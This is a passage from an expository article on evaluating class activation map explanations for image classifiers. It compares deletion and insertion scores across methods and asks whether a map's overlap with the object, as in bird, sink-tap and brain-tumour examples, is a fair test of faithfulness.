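Score-CAM covers the bird best, but its peak misses the bird in nearly half the photographs. On deletion, where lower is better, it scores 0.426, compared with 0.164 for Shu's method. The best of the three CAM methods scored only 0.409. The CAM maps are coarse and enlarged, while Shu's has pixel-level detail, and the random controls showed that deletion can favour fine detail for the wrong reasons. However, Shu's method also beat the best CAM on insertion by 13.4 percentage points, which makes it more likely that its ranking is better.

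The bird example from the first section shows why a map should rank the object's parts correctly as well as cover the object. One map ranks the regions head, body, branch, sky, and another ranks them body, head, branch, sky. The top two regions in each map make up the whole bird, so both maps overlap its outline perfectly. But the head affects the network's prediction more, and the map that ranks it first scores better on both insertion (0.65 versus 0.59) and deletion (0.29 versus 0.34).

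Shu also measured how the focus on the bird arises. With only the channels that had positive weights for the class, 42.5% of the squared strength fell on the bird, and the share was the same with only the negative ones. Adding the two together raised the share to 72.2%, because much of the background cancelled out. Score-CAM can't cancel background this way, because its softmax makes every weight positive. Its maps still had the highest overlap, which suggests that broad coverage and background cancellation are separate properties.

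### Is object focus a virtue?

Object focus is the goal for someone who wants to locate objects with a network trained only on class labels. It is also somewhat useful for checking explanations. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* considers it reasonable to expect a dependable map to overlap with the object. If a classifier is accurate and its classes appear on many different backgrounds, most of the evidence is probably on the object, so a map that highlights the sky is suspect.

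The expectation fails when the network uses the object's surroundings. Zhang and colleagues show a map for "sink" that peaks on the tap. They count this as a failure and attribute it to taps and sinks usually appearing together. But if the network recognises sinks by their taps, the map is right, as with the car and the road in the first section. A map that highlighted only the basin would then be misleading, yet it would score a hit.

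Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's median lift was 1.30 for gliomas and 3.01 for meningiomas, two kinds of brain tumour that were of similar size in their scans. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and make it swell. The classifier may use that swelling, which lies outside the tumour outline, and a faithful map would then score badly. The researchers did not test this, but hiding the tumour and the swollen tissue in turn would show which one the prediction depends on.

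A low score can also result from a coarse feature map. The pituitary tumours in the same scans cover 1.41% of the image, or 0.9 cells of an 8 × 8 feature map, and Grad-CAM's peak hit them only 1.3% of the time. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues added a 30 × 30 layer to their own method, its hit rate on these tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7%. They estimate that a target must cover about four cells for the deepest layer alone to locate it reliably.

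Object focus is a fair test of faithfulness when the network is known to rely on the object. Danese and colleagues trained networks to detect a checkerboard square among other patterns, and kept only scenes that the network classified correctly both with and without the square. With roughly 200 forward passes per image, the peak of RISE's map fell on the square about 98% of the time in images 512 pixels wide, but 25% at 8,192 pixels. RISE's grid cells grow with the image, so at 8,192 pixels one cell is far larger than the square.
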